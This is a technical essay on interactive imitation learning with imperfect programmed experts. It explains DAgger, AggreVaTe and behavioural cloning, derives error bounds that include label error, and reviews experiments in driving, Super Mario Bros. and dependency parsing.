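# Imperfect experts in interactive imitation learning: who can label the states a learner reaches by its own mistakes

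## How an expert labels the states a learner reaches

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert. The usual reason for using it is that people can often demonstrate a task they would not know how to program (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). The simplest methods record the expert at work and train on the recording. In interactive imitation learning, the learner acts for itself and makes its own mistakes, and an expert then supplies the action it should have taken in each situation it reached. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

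The expert is often a program rather than a person. A program can label thousands of states without tiring, but it may drive or play worse than the person it stands in for, and the learner copies its labels whether or not they are good. How much of the program's imperfection the learner picks up, and whether a weaker system that people trust could teach a stronger one that they don't, depend on details of the procedure, beginning with which states the expert has to label.

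### A driver who never leaves the centre

A state is everything about a situation that matters for the next decision. For a car keeping to its lane, the state is its position, heading and speed, and the road ahead, though the learner may get only a camera image. An action is what the system does next, here a steering angle. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. One run of the task is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, T. If a policy steers five times a second, a one-minute episode has T = 300.

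Behavioural cloning, a name Osa and colleagues credit to a 1996 paper by Bain and Sammut, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A person drives while a recorder stores each state with the action the person took, and training then adjusts the policy to match the recorded actions.

Suppose a policy is trained on images recorded while a careful driver keeps to the centre of the lane. The policy is almost perfect on those images, but on the road it steers very slightly too far left. The view from a hand's width off-centre looks much like the view from the centre, so the policy carries straight on. Some seconds later the car is a metre to the left. The recording has no images from there, so it has no example of how to come back. The policy must now extrapolate, and a bad output takes the car even further from anything in the recording.

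Covariate shift is the general name for this mismatch between the states seen in training and those reached in use. It makes errors compound, and in the worst case they grow with the square of the horizon.

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The human drivers kept to the middle of the road, so the camera images used for training never showed the view from a misaligned van. Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each image into 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. For each new image, the software also computed the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for.

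About 25 years later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) did much the same at NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They had about 72 hours of human driving, but warned that a network trained on this data alone would let the car drift slowly off the road. They took off-centre views from two side cameras, simulated further shifts and rotations, and labelled each altered image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper place within two seconds. In both projects, a person demonstrated driving in the centre, and a formula supplied the recoveries from the positions in the altered images, where no person had steered.

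Recording more of the same driving does little to fill the gap. Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering policy for a kart-racing game on a person's laps, and extra laps did not improve it because the laps were nearly all alike. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of the number of labels from the effect of which states are labelled, by comparing behavioural cloning and DAgger with 111,555 labels each. In retrieving objects from a cluttered space, cloning succeeded 78.8% of the time and DAgger 90.7%. More data did help cloning, which had reached only 66.7% with 26,373 labels. But a single round of labels on the learner's own states raised the success rate to 87.1%, with about half of the 111,555 labels.

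### The DAgger procedure

DAgger replaces the made-up images with states that the learner really reaches. It runs as follows.

1. The expert controls the car for some episodes, and behavioural cloning on the recording produces a first policy.
2. The current policy drives new episodes, alone or sharing control with the expert. The shared policy in round i is π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, where π* is the expert's policy and π̂_i the learner's. At each decision the expert's action goes to the wheels with probability β_i, and the learner's action otherwise.
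3. The expert supplies an action for every state in those episodes, whoever was in control when the car got there.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Training on the whole collection produces the next policy, and the procedure returns to step 2. After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy did best on a validation test.

When the learner is in control and drifts left, the expert's label in step 3, "steer right", is added to the dataset but doesn't move the car, so the car keeps drifting. After retraining, the policy can return from a metre out, but it may overshoot and arrive on the right of the lane at an angle that no earlier episode contained. The expert labels those states in the next round. In the kart game, the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15.

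Step 4 keeps the old data so that the learner doesn't lose what it learned earlier, a problem Pomerleau had already met. If his driver finished on a long straight, the network trained on the latest images and lost what it had learned about bends, so he kept a buffer of 200 varied examples. DAgger keeps all the data and chooses each new policy to best fit all the labels so far.

Early policies, trained on little data, make mistakes that lead to states a later policy will never visit, and labels there are mostly wasted. The weight β gives the expert some of the decisions, which keeps the episodes closer to sensible driving. Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, when there is no learner yet, and then multiply it by a constant p each round. They also tried setting it to zero straight after the first round, and report that this simple version often works best in practice.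 Their proof requires only that the average of β over the rounds tend to zero.

The speed at which β falls matters because even a small chance of the expert acting at each step adds up over a long run. Ross and colleagues ran some of their tests on the platform game Super Mario Bros., where a completed stage takes about 150 decisions. With p = 0.5, β is down to about 6% in the fifth round, but the chance that the learner makes all 150 decisions itself is still below one in ten thousand. By the tenth round it is about three in four. Ross and colleagues prove that the gap between the states reached under shared control and those the learner would reach alone is at most 2Tβ, where T is the number of decisions in a run. The gap can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative until β falls below 1/T. Before then, the states the expert labels may still depend a good deal on the expert's own actions.

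Behavioural cloning minimises the average disagreement ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_π*, the distribution of states the expert visits. DAgger aims to minimise the same quantity over d_π, the distribution of states the learner visits. Because d_π changes every time the policy changes, a single batch of data is not enough.

DAgger also changes the expert's job. A driver who records demonstrations chooses the states as well as the actions, and never needs to know what to do with two wheels on the verge. An expert who labels for DAgger has to label the states that a half-trained policy reaches, including some that no competent driver would have got into.

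### Why the labeller is often a program

The expert must label every visited state in every round. The kart experiment used about 1,000 labels per lap, with one lap per round for 20 rounds. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels per round, also for 20 rounds. That is 100,000 labels in total, even though an average player finds the game fairly easy at the difficulty used.

People can label the states a learner reaches, but they are badly suited to it. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, point out that it is easy to record a person's steering while they drive, but that people struggle to give the right steering angle for sensor data from a car that something else is driving. Usually, only occasional human interventions are recorded. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when a person and a policy share control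 in real time, the constant switching between them makes the system oscillate. Two ways to reduce these problems are to ask the person for fewer labels or to replace the person. The methods surveyed in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) take the first approach, requesting labels for only a subset of the visited states, for instance those where a classifier predicts that the learner is unsafe.

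Four kinds of program commonly do the labelling:

- A planner works out what would follow from each possible action, as in the Mario experiment, where it could simulate the game's future exactly.
- A search algorithm looks for a good route to the goal, as in *IndustryNav* (2025), a test of navigation in simulated industrial sites that takes its labels from the path-finding algorithm A*.
- A controller computes the action from measurements and a formula, like the steering law that *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) applies to synthetic images of a car out of position.
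- Another neural network, often larger or better informed than the learner, supplies the actions it would take itself; in imitation's *Train an Agent using the DAgger Algorithm*, a software library's tutorial, the "expert" is a downloaded network that had already learned the task by trial and error.

A program that can do the task often cannot replace the learner, because it depends on privileged information, meaning information that the learner will not have in use. The Mario planner reads the game's internal state, while the learner gets features of the screen image. Roach, the coach network in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, drives in the CARLA traffic simulator from a bird's-eye map that the simulator draws with the true positions of vehicles and pedestrians, while the learner it trains has one camera. Other programs need expensive sensors or more computation than a car's onboard computer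 can handle.

### The labeller and the target expert

Ross and colleagues use π* for the policy that demonstrates, the policy that labels, and the standard by which they judge the result. This is harmless when one expert fills all three roles, but it obscures the distinction between the roles when a program does the labelling.

The target expert, usually a person, is the one whose behaviour the training is meant to reproduce. The labeller supplies the action to copy in a given state. DAgger trains the learner to match the labeller, so the target expert has no influence beyond any demonstrations it gave at the start. On the states the learner visits, the imitation error, ε, is how often the learner's action differs from the labeller's, and the label error, δ, is how often the labeller's action differs from the target expert's. Engineers can watch ε fall during training, but they can measure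 δ only by asking the target expert about some of the same states.

In the lane example, the careful driver is the target expert and a program is the labeller. The program can fall short of the driver in three different ways.

The program that labels the states may simply be weaker everywhere, so that it wanders a little even in the centre of the lane and brakes late on an empty road. CARLA's built-in driver, the Autopilot, has perfect information about the simulated traffic, but it follows hand-written rules, and Zhang and colleagues judge its skills not comparable to a human expert's. Anyone who lets such a program drive will see this weakness, but its effect on the learner is less obvious. Zhang and colleagues hold that a network trained by imitation cannot outperform the expert it imitates. That is a reasonable presumption if the expert makes the same mistake every time, but if its mistakes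 are haphazard, training tends to average them out, and the learner could in principle end up steadier than the expert.

A program can also be good on its own states and poor elsewhere. Suppose the labeller is a network cloned from the careful driver's recordings. In the centre of the lane, it is indistinguishable from the driver. A metre to the left, it lacks the same data as the learner, and its output may well be close to "straight ahead". DAgger would record that as the correct answer, and the learner would then drive steadily along the edge of the lane, in agreement with its labeller. Watching the labeller drive would not reveal the problem, because it rarely gets that far out by itself. Pomerleau describes a network with a similar weakness. He trained it on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved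 from one side of the road to the other, because it had learned to steer by the ditch more than by the road. As a labeller, that network would have been reliable in one direction only. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it records experts only in states they reached themselves, whereas DAgger also collects labels in states the learner reaches.

The last possibility is that the program drives competently but differently from the person. When the car is a metre off course, the program follows NVIDIA's rule and brings it back in two seconds, while the person might take five or six. Both are safe, so almost none of the high label error in those states matters for safety, though it matters if the aim was to reproduce this driver's style. Mixing the person's demonstrations and the program's later labels in one dataset can cause problems, because a policy trained to minimise squared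 error learns the average of conflicting answers. Averaging a slow return and a quick one is harmless. But if a parked van blocks the way, and the person passes it on the left and the program on the right, the average is to drive into the van.

### Two meanings of "off-distribution"

Discussions of the second fault often call a state "off-distribution" without specifying whose distribution they mean. The state can be rare or absent in the human's demonstrations, or it can lie outside the labeller's own experience, and either can be true without the other. A careful driver's recordings rarely include a position a metre off-centre, but that position is routine for a steering controller that engineers have tested across the full width of the lane. Conversely, the driver may pass roadworks every morning and record many traffic cones, while the labeller was trained in a simulator without them.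 The program's labels are then least reliable in states that the demonstrations cover well, and a designer who worried only about states missing from the demonstrations would not think to check them.

A labeller can also be competent in states it never visits. The Mario planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A learner cloned from its play would walk right up to an obstacle and stay stuck there, because no demonstration began from that spot. Under DAgger, the planner labelled those states, and the learner got free. The planner did not need past experience beside an obstacle because it could simulate the next moves from wherever Mario stood.

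A network has no such fallback, so its answers depend on the states it met in training. Roach learned from scratch by trial and error, over 10 million steps, in episodes that could end in a collision, a wrong turn or a blocked road. Its training probably included far more states near the edges of the road than that of any network cloned from a careful driver, although a skilled driver would rarely reach such states in normal use.

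## What the theorems guarantee when labels are wrong

In imitation learning theory, a policy's score is its total cost. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, so an episode of T decisions costs at most T, and J(π) is the average total when policy π makes every decision. For a car, a decision might cost 0 on the road and 1 off it. The learner never observes these costs, so training can only reduce how often it disagrees with its labeller. The theorems use the rate of disagreement to bound the extra cost.

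### From T²ε to uTε

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit that grows with the square of the horizon:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit. The learner has a chance ε of going wrong at each decision, and a mistake at decision t can spoil all T − t decisions after it. Summing ε(T − t) over all T decisions gives an expected total of at most εT(T − 1)/2 spoiled decisions. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 50, or half of all decisions.

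This is a worst case, but some tasks show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's 2006 example, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the model's own last output. With a 1% error rate in training, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, compared with one if errors were independent.

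Ross and Bagnell's paper also introduced a remedy, forward training, which trains a separate policy for each decision in the episode. The expert demonstrates the first decision, and cloning produces policy 1. Policy 1 then makes the first decision in new episodes, the expert labels the resulting states, and those labels train policy 2. This continues until there are T policies, each trained on the states it will meet. A minute of steering at five decisions a second would need 300 policies, and the car could not complete an episode alone until the last one was trained.

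How much this helps depends on recoverability, u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Bagnell and colleagues compare a misstep in a flat field, which costs almost nothing, with a misstep on a narrow mountain ridge. If ε is the rate of disagreement on the learner's own states, the limit becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

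With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1. On the ridge, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

The proof compares a series of hybrid drivers. In hybrid t, the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest, so hybrid 0 is the expert and hybrid T is the learner. Hybrids t − 1 and t differ in one decision only. The learner has brought the car to the same state in both, and the expert finishes the episode in both. Let Q(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish. Summing the differences gives an exact equation, the performance-difference lemma:

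J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ_t E[ Q(s, learner's action) − Q(s, expert's action) ]

E averages over the states the learner reaches at decision t. Each bracket is zero where the two agree and at most u where they don't, so the total is at most uTε.

DAgger achieves nearly the same limit with a single policy. To prove it, Ross and colleagues treated the training rounds as online learning. In each round the training rule picks a policy, and the states this policy reaches determine its loss. A rule has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has no regret when the loss is bounded and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. Some policy in the sequence then has a total cost at most uTε_N above the expert's, plus a constant, where ε_N is the loss of that best policy.

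This result requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and unlimited episodes in each round. With only a few episodes per round, the required number of rounds grows with (uT)². A lap of the kart game has about 1,000 decisions, so even with u = 1 the theorem would require about a million rounds, up to a constant factor. Ross and colleagues think a sharper analysis might reduce this to the order of T, or about 1,000. The theorem gives a reason to expect DAgger to work eventually, but it doesn't explain why their kart stopped falling off the track after only 15 rounds.

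### Whose cost is on the right-hand side

In all of these limits, "the expert" is whoever supplies the labels, and the proofs don't require that expert to be good. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the expert is an arbitrary policy that "is not assumed to be optimal". If a program crashes at every set of roadworks and the learner copies it perfectly, ε is zero and the theorem still holds, even though the learner crashes too.

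Letting the program drive guarantees a learner nearly as good as the human only if the program is nearly as good as the human and uTε, the most by which the learner can do worse than the program, is small. The size of u depends on how well the program recovers from mistakes. The network cloned from the careful driver's recordings, for example, cannot bring the car back from the edge of the lane. One mistake that takes the car there can make the rest of the drive much worse, so u is large.

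A small u doesn't prove that the labeller is good, either. If the program will crash from a given state whatever the learner does next, a wrong action there adds nothing to the cost.

A limit that compares the learner with the target expert directly has to include the label error, δ. None of the papers discussed here states it in this form, but it follows from the performance-difference lemma in a few steps. Let the target expert, say a human driver, be the one who finishes the episodes, so that u now measures how well the human recovers. The lemma then gives the learner's extra cost over the human as a sum over the learner's own states, and each state contributes at most u, and only if learner and human disagree there. They can disagree only if the learner differs from the labeller, which happens at rate ε, or the labeller differs from the human, which happens at rate δ. So they disagree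 in at most a fraction ε + δ of the states, and

J(learner) ≤ J(human) + uT(ε + δ)

With T = 100, u = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the extra cost is at most 6, compared with at most 1 if the labels were perfect. Further training can shrink the part of the bound due to ε, but the 5 units due to δ remain however closely the learner copies its labels.

If the engineers had compared the labeller with the human on the human's own recordings, instead of on the learner's states, and found δ = 0.01, they would have forecast an extra cost of at most 2, when the true limit was 6. A labeller that is wrong 1% of the time on familiar states and always wrong at the edge of the lane has a δ of about 0.05 if the learner spends just 4% of its time at the edge. The learner's states also change with each round of training, so a δ measured in an early round may not hold for the final policy.

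### Disagreements that cost nothing

The ε + δ limit counts every disagreement as being as harmful as possible, so it is too pessimistic about a labeller that is competent but different, such as the program that steers back to the centre faster than the human would.

The same lemma gives a finer limit. In states where the learner copies its labeller, the extra cost is that of the labeller's action. Let c be the average extra cost of following the label for one decision on learner-visited states, with the human finishing the episode afterwards, and count labels that improve on the human's action as zero. Then

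J(learner) ≤ J(human) + T(uε + c)

Suppose, as before, that the labeller disagrees with the human in five states out of 100, but four of the disagreements are harmless and the fifth has a cost of 0.5. Then c is 0.005, and the limit falls from 6 to 1.5. If instead only one label in 1,000 is wrong, but it sends the car over a cliff at a cost of 50, c is 0.05 and the labels contribute up to 5 units of cost. That is as much as if 5% of labels were wrong at a cost of one unit each, and a check of a few hundred states would probably miss the error.

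This definition has the human finish the episode, which can make a labeller's habits look safer in any single state than they are. Putting off a turn by one decision does no harm while there is still room to make it, but a labeller who always puts it off will eventually bring the learner to a state where the delay is harmful. The average c includes that state because the learner visits it, but engineers who sampled only the approach to the junction would find nothing wrong.

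Counting disagreements makes little sense for steering angles, since two drivers almost never choose exactly the same angle. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) restates the DAgger limit so that it also covers distances between actions. There, u is the rate at which cost rises as the action moves away from the expert's. The step to a different target expert still works, because the distance from learner to human is at most the distance from learner to labeller plus the distance from labeller to human.

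If the aim is to reproduce one driver's style, the learner is judged by how often its decisions differ from the driver's. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, they differ on at most 6 decisions in 100, and the finer limit does not lower this bound.

### Two good answers and a bad average

So far each state has had one label, but a dataset that combines human demonstrations with a program's labels can contain two for the same state. Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert, and that anyone using several experts must decide which to imitate or how to combine them.

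Return to the parked van. Write −1 for steering to the left of it and +1 for steering to the right. The human always chooses −1 and the program always chooses +1, and each has labelled the same view equally often. A policy that outputs x has an average squared error of

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

The error is 2 for either safe answer and lowest, at 1, for x = 0, which takes the car into the van. If the program supplies 80% of the labels, the best fit is 0.6. Since each round of DAgger adds more of the program's labels, the fitted action moves from the human's −1 towards the program's +1, passing through 0. An engineer who watched only the training error would see nothing unusual at that point.

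DAgger's proof needs a strongly convex loss. Squared error, a natural choice for steering, is strongly convex for a linear controller when combined with a penalty on large weights, as in the kart experiment. But minimizing it can average two good steering commands into a bad one.

A policy that outputs probabilities avoids averaging left and right, and would learn to choose each half the time. But if it draws a new action five times a second, it may swerve back and forth until the car's position favours one side. Another fix is to have the program relabel the human's demonstrations too. Every state then has one consistent label, but the human's way of driving no longer influences the result.

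### Learning from costs instead of actions

A learner that treats all disagreements as equal can also end up in the wrong states. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff at once would agree with the expert almost all the time, and DAgger might learn it.

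AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) replaces the expert's action as the label with the expert's cost-to-go, which is the quantity Q in the lemma. In each episode, the learner drives until a random moment and then tries an action, possibly one chosen at random. The expert takes the controls from there until the end. The total cost from that moment becomes the label for that state and action. After each round, the learner trains on all the data so far to favour the actions with the lowest cost-to-go. If actions near the cliff lead to falls even when the expert takes over, the labels measure how bad those actions are.

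The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's but no separate u. After enough rounds, and with unlimited data, the average extra cost over the expert is at most Tε_class. The term ε_class is the average gap between the cost-to-go of the actions chosen by the best policy available to the learner and the lowest cost-to-go of any action, so it already weights each mistake by the cost it adds.

A learner trained with AggreVaTe could do better than a weak labeller. The network described earlier, for example, outputs "straight ahead" at the edge of the lane. Under AggreVaTe, some episodes will try a slight right turn there before the labeller takes over. The car then points towards the centre, and driving straight on brings it back to where the labeller is competent. The turn therefore has a lower recorded cost than going straight, even though the labeller would never have chosen it. Later work on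 bad reference policies set out to exploit this possibility of outperforming the labeller.

In exchange, AggreVaTe needs a measurable cost and an expert who will take over a moving car from a half-trained policy. Its basic form also collects only one label per episode, while DAgger collects one per decision.

Ross and Bagnell describe a case in which their method fails. A short road to the goal runs along a narrow ridge, and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the ridge, so its cost-to-go is lower for the short road. No policy the learner can represent can stay on the ridge, although some could manage the long road. The learner still takes the short road and eventually falls, because it is trained on costs that are correct for the expert but far too low for the learner.

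### When the learner cannot match its labeller

The ridge is an example of the agnostic setting. A learner's policy class is the set of policies it can represent. The setting is realizable if this class includes the labeller's policy and agnostic if it might not. Labellers with privileged information often put the learner in the agnostic setting, because no policy that relies on a camera can react to a pedestrian who appears only on the simulator's map.

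Li and Zhang's restatement of the DAgger theorem splits the imitation error into the regret, which shrinks as training continues, and the disagreement with the labeller that remains for the best policy in the class, which may not shrink. Suppose the camera misses important information often enough that even the best policy disagrees with its labeller in 3% of states. With T = 100, u = 1 and δ = 0.05, more rounds, larger datasets and better optimisation cannot bring the limit on extra cost over the human below 8. Of that, 3 comes from the information the camera misses and 5 from the labeller's errors.

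There is also a computational problem, since someone has to find that best policy. Earlier efficient methods relied on convex losses or on a few special policy classes, such as linear ones. Li and Zhang's algorithm works for any policy class when the actions are discrete. It keeps an ensemble of policies and trains each one on the expert's labels together with randomly labelled extra examples, which keep the sequence of policies from changing too abruptly between rounds. It needs two other things:

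- a training routine that always finds the policy with the fewest classification errors on a given dataset;
- a supply of sample states broad enough to cover everywhere that any policy in the class might go.

Li and Zhang cite an earlier impossibility result to explain why the training routine alone would not be enough. They also tested a simpler variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, which does not use the sample states. Both versions beat ordinary DAgger and behavioural cloning on several simulated control tasks. In these theorems, the labels come from the expert the learner is meant to match, so the theorems cover a learner that is too limited to match the expert, but not an expert whose labels are wrong.

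### Whether interaction is needed at all

The improvement from T² to T is still a standard argument for interactive training. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats it to motivate training language-model agents. But Foster and colleagues showed that the comparison was unfair to cloning.

They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Most people who train language models already use it. With n recorded episodes from a deterministic expert, and |Π| policies in the learner's class, the extra cost is at most of order

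R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total cost an episode can have. The corresponding limit for DAgger is uT · log|Π| / n. R is never more than T, so cloning's limit is as good as DAgger's unless u is well below 1.

This doesn't contradict the T²ε theorem, which is about errors per decision. In the older analysis, n episodes reduce the error per decision to about log|Π| / n, and multiplying by T² gives the quadratic result. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, which is also about log|Π| / n. The learner loses nothing relative to the expert in an episode without a departure, and at most T in an episode with one. The chance of a departure is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree.

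They then proved that no method can do better on every task. They constructed a task with two states and two actions in which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an extra cost of at least order T / n, even though u is 1. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) calls the finding surprising given earlier results favouring interaction.

The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and that one set of parameters serves every step of the episode. Foster and colleagues met the first condition in their experiments by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. Longer episodes did not make imitation significantly worse for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. Longer sequences did make it worse in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

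They also list cases where interaction helps. If each step has its own policy, DAgger can need far fewer episodes than cloning. DAgger can also help when the expert's first move is complicated and random but any mistake is easy to correct at the second. It can get the first move wrong and learn the correction, while a cloned policy has to learn the first move. In another construction, only an interactive learner can use costs-to-go like AggreVaTe's. In yet another, a learner identifies the expert quickly by deliberately visiting a revealing state that DAgger would never visit. They call two of these constructions somewhat contrived, and they leave a detailed study of the agnostic setting to others. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does give an error bound for log-loss cloning in that setting. The bound is the sum of an error that shrinks with more data and, as in DAgger's bound, a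 term for the distance between the expert and the learner's class.

For a project with a human expert and an imperfect program, the choice therefore depends on how often a clone of the human makes mistakes, as well as on whether the limit is quadratic or linear. Cloning the human involves no label error, because the human chose every recorded action. If the clone matches what the human would have done at every decision in 96% of its 100-decision episodes, its extra cost is at most 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is lower than the limit of 6 for a learner whose programmed labeller has δ = 0.05. If the clone departs from the human in half of its episodes, its limit is 50, far higher than that of the learner using the program's flawed labels.

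Random label errors strengthen the case for interaction. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a labeller that gives the right action most of the time but, with probability η, draws one from a noise distribution. It compares the learner with the expert without this noise. If the noisy expert also makes the recordings, cloning can need a number of episodes that grows as (1 − η)^(−T). With η = 0.05, this factor is about 170 for T = 100 decisions and nearly 5 million for T = 300. Cloning can need this many because a long recording almost always contains a mistake, so the later part of a clean episode hardly ever appears in the data. If the noisy expert instead labels the learner's own states, the number of episodes grows only polynomially with T.

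Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7. Its teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token and produced only noise after an error. Their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. Cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions with the teacher, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own text, scored by another model.

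Random noise also shows how loose the ε + δ limit can be. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and the learner always takes the right action, it disagrees with only the wrong labels. Then ε and δ are both 0.05, and the limit is 10 even though the learner has no extra cost.

If nobody knows how the noise works, this result requires that the clean expert be deterministic and that the right action be more likely than any single wrong one in every state. Without some condition like this, the labels may not contain enough information to identify the clean expert. A labeller that says "straight ahead" every time the car is at the edge of the lane fails the condition there, because it gives the same wrong label however often it is asked.

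### What remains unproved for neural networks

The limits uTε and uT(ε + δ) hold for any policy, including a neural network, however it was trained. They follow from the lemma, which requires only the rates of disagreement on the final learner's states. If engineers could measure ε, δ and u on those states, they could use the limits without any theory of training.

The claim that training will make ε small rests on assumptions that neural networks may not meet. DAgger's proof needs a strongly convex loss, or some other guarantee of no regret. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and nobody has shown that retraining one on an expanding dataset has no regret in general. Li and Zhang's proof does not need convexity, but their training routine must find the best possible classifier every time, which gradient descent on a large network does not guarantee. Foster and colleagues'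 analysis does extend to classes of deep networks, but it assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest log loss and that the network can represent the expert. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that DAgger's improved limits depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

None of these theorems bounds δ, and u is hard to measure because it is a maximum over actions that nobody would try in a real car.

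## Experiments with programmed experts in games, simulators and parsers

Researchers have to estimate the label error and its effects from experiments. Programs are convenient labellers because an experimenter can deliberately weaken one and leave the rest of the training unchanged. The earliest DAgger experiments show how far a simple learner can fall short even with labellers that are close to perfect.

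### The original DAgger tests

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks. A person labelled the states in the kart game, a planner labelled those in Super Mario Bros., and the handwriting dataset already included the correct letters as labels.

The learner was much simpler than the Mario planner, which read the game's internal state and simulated its future. It used four linear classifiers, which predicted five times a second whether to press left, right, jump and speed. Each game image was represented as a grid of 22 by 22 cells centred on Mario, with 14 yes-or-no features per cell for things like ground, enemies and blocks. The grids from the last four images, together with Mario's condition and his last six actions, gave 27,152 features.

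Ross and colleagues scored each policy by how far Mario got before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. Stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's best policies averaged 3,030 units when the planner's share of the decisions halved each round, and 2,980 when the learner acted alone after the first round. Both distances are about 70% of a typical stage. The planner was near-optimal, so most of the shortfall must come from imitation error, since the learner's four linear classifiers cannot reproduce a search through future game states, however good the labels are.

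Ross and colleagues suggest a reason for the small difference between 3,030 and 2,980. When the learner acted alone in the early rounds, Mario was often stuck against one obstacle, and the planner labelled nearly the same state again and again. If the planner occasionally chose an action, Mario got free and went on to states worth labelling. Too much help slowed learning, though. When the planner's share of the decisions fell by only 10% each round, the policy was still improving when the experiment stopped after 20 rounds.

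Ross and colleagues also compared DAgger with two other interactive methods, SMILe and SEARN. SMILe keeps the policies from all its rounds and picks one at random for each decision. In the kart game, its learner still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because it kept picking bad policies from the mixture. DAgger's single retrained policy had stopped falling off by round 15. In Mario, DAgger did better than both methods at every setting they tried.

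The handwriting task used about 6,600 words, which the learner had to read one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter alone got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, always the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained the classifier with its own guess of the previous letter as the input, mistakes included, and reached 85.5%.

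Labelling is easy here because the correct fourth letter of a word is the same whatever the learner wrote for the third. In many other language tasks, an early mistake changes the best next action.

### A labeller for a parser that has already gone wrong

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "She reads old books", the parent of "old" is "books", and the parent of both "She" and "books" is "reads". The main verb gets an artificial parent, ROOT, which in this example stands at the end of the sentence.

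One common kind of parser works through the sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of words that still need a parent. It has three actions:

- SHIFT moves the next waiting word onto the stack.
- REDUCELEFT makes the next waiting word the parent of the top word on the stack, and removes the top word.
- REDUCERIGHT makes the second word on the stack the parent of the top word, and removes the top word.

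The training data contain the correct tree for each sentence, but training a learner requires the action to take at each step. A static oracle turns the tree into one fixed list of actions. For this sentence the list is SHIFT, REDUCELEFT, SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCELEFT, SHIFT, REDUCERIGHT, REDUCELEFT, and a parser that follows it gets all four parents right.

Suppose the learner mistakenly shifts at the second decision. "She" is then below "reads" on the stack, and no sequence of actions can make "reads" its parent any more. The table compares the fixed list with the best action at each decision, assuming the learner makes no further mistakes.

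| Decision | Stack (top word last) | Still waiting | Fixed list | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | She reads old books ROOT | SHIFT | SHIFT |
| 2 (learner shifts) | She | reads old books ROOT | REDUCELEFT | REDUCELEFT |
| 3 | She reads | old books ROOT | SHIFT | SHIFT |
| 4 | She reads old | books ROOT | SHIFT | REDUCELEFT |
| 5 | She reads | books ROOT | REDUCELEFT | SHIFT |

At decision 4, REDUCELEFT gives "old" its correct parent, and the parser can still get three of the four words right. If the parser follows the list and shifts instead, "old" can no longer get its correct parent either, and only "reads" still can.

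A dynamic oracle finds the best tree still reachable from the current state and gives an action that leads to it. Goldberg and Nivre developed such oracles in 2012 and 2013. A static oracle makes no label errors while the parser stays on the correct path but labels other states poorly, a weakness that a check on correct parses would miss.

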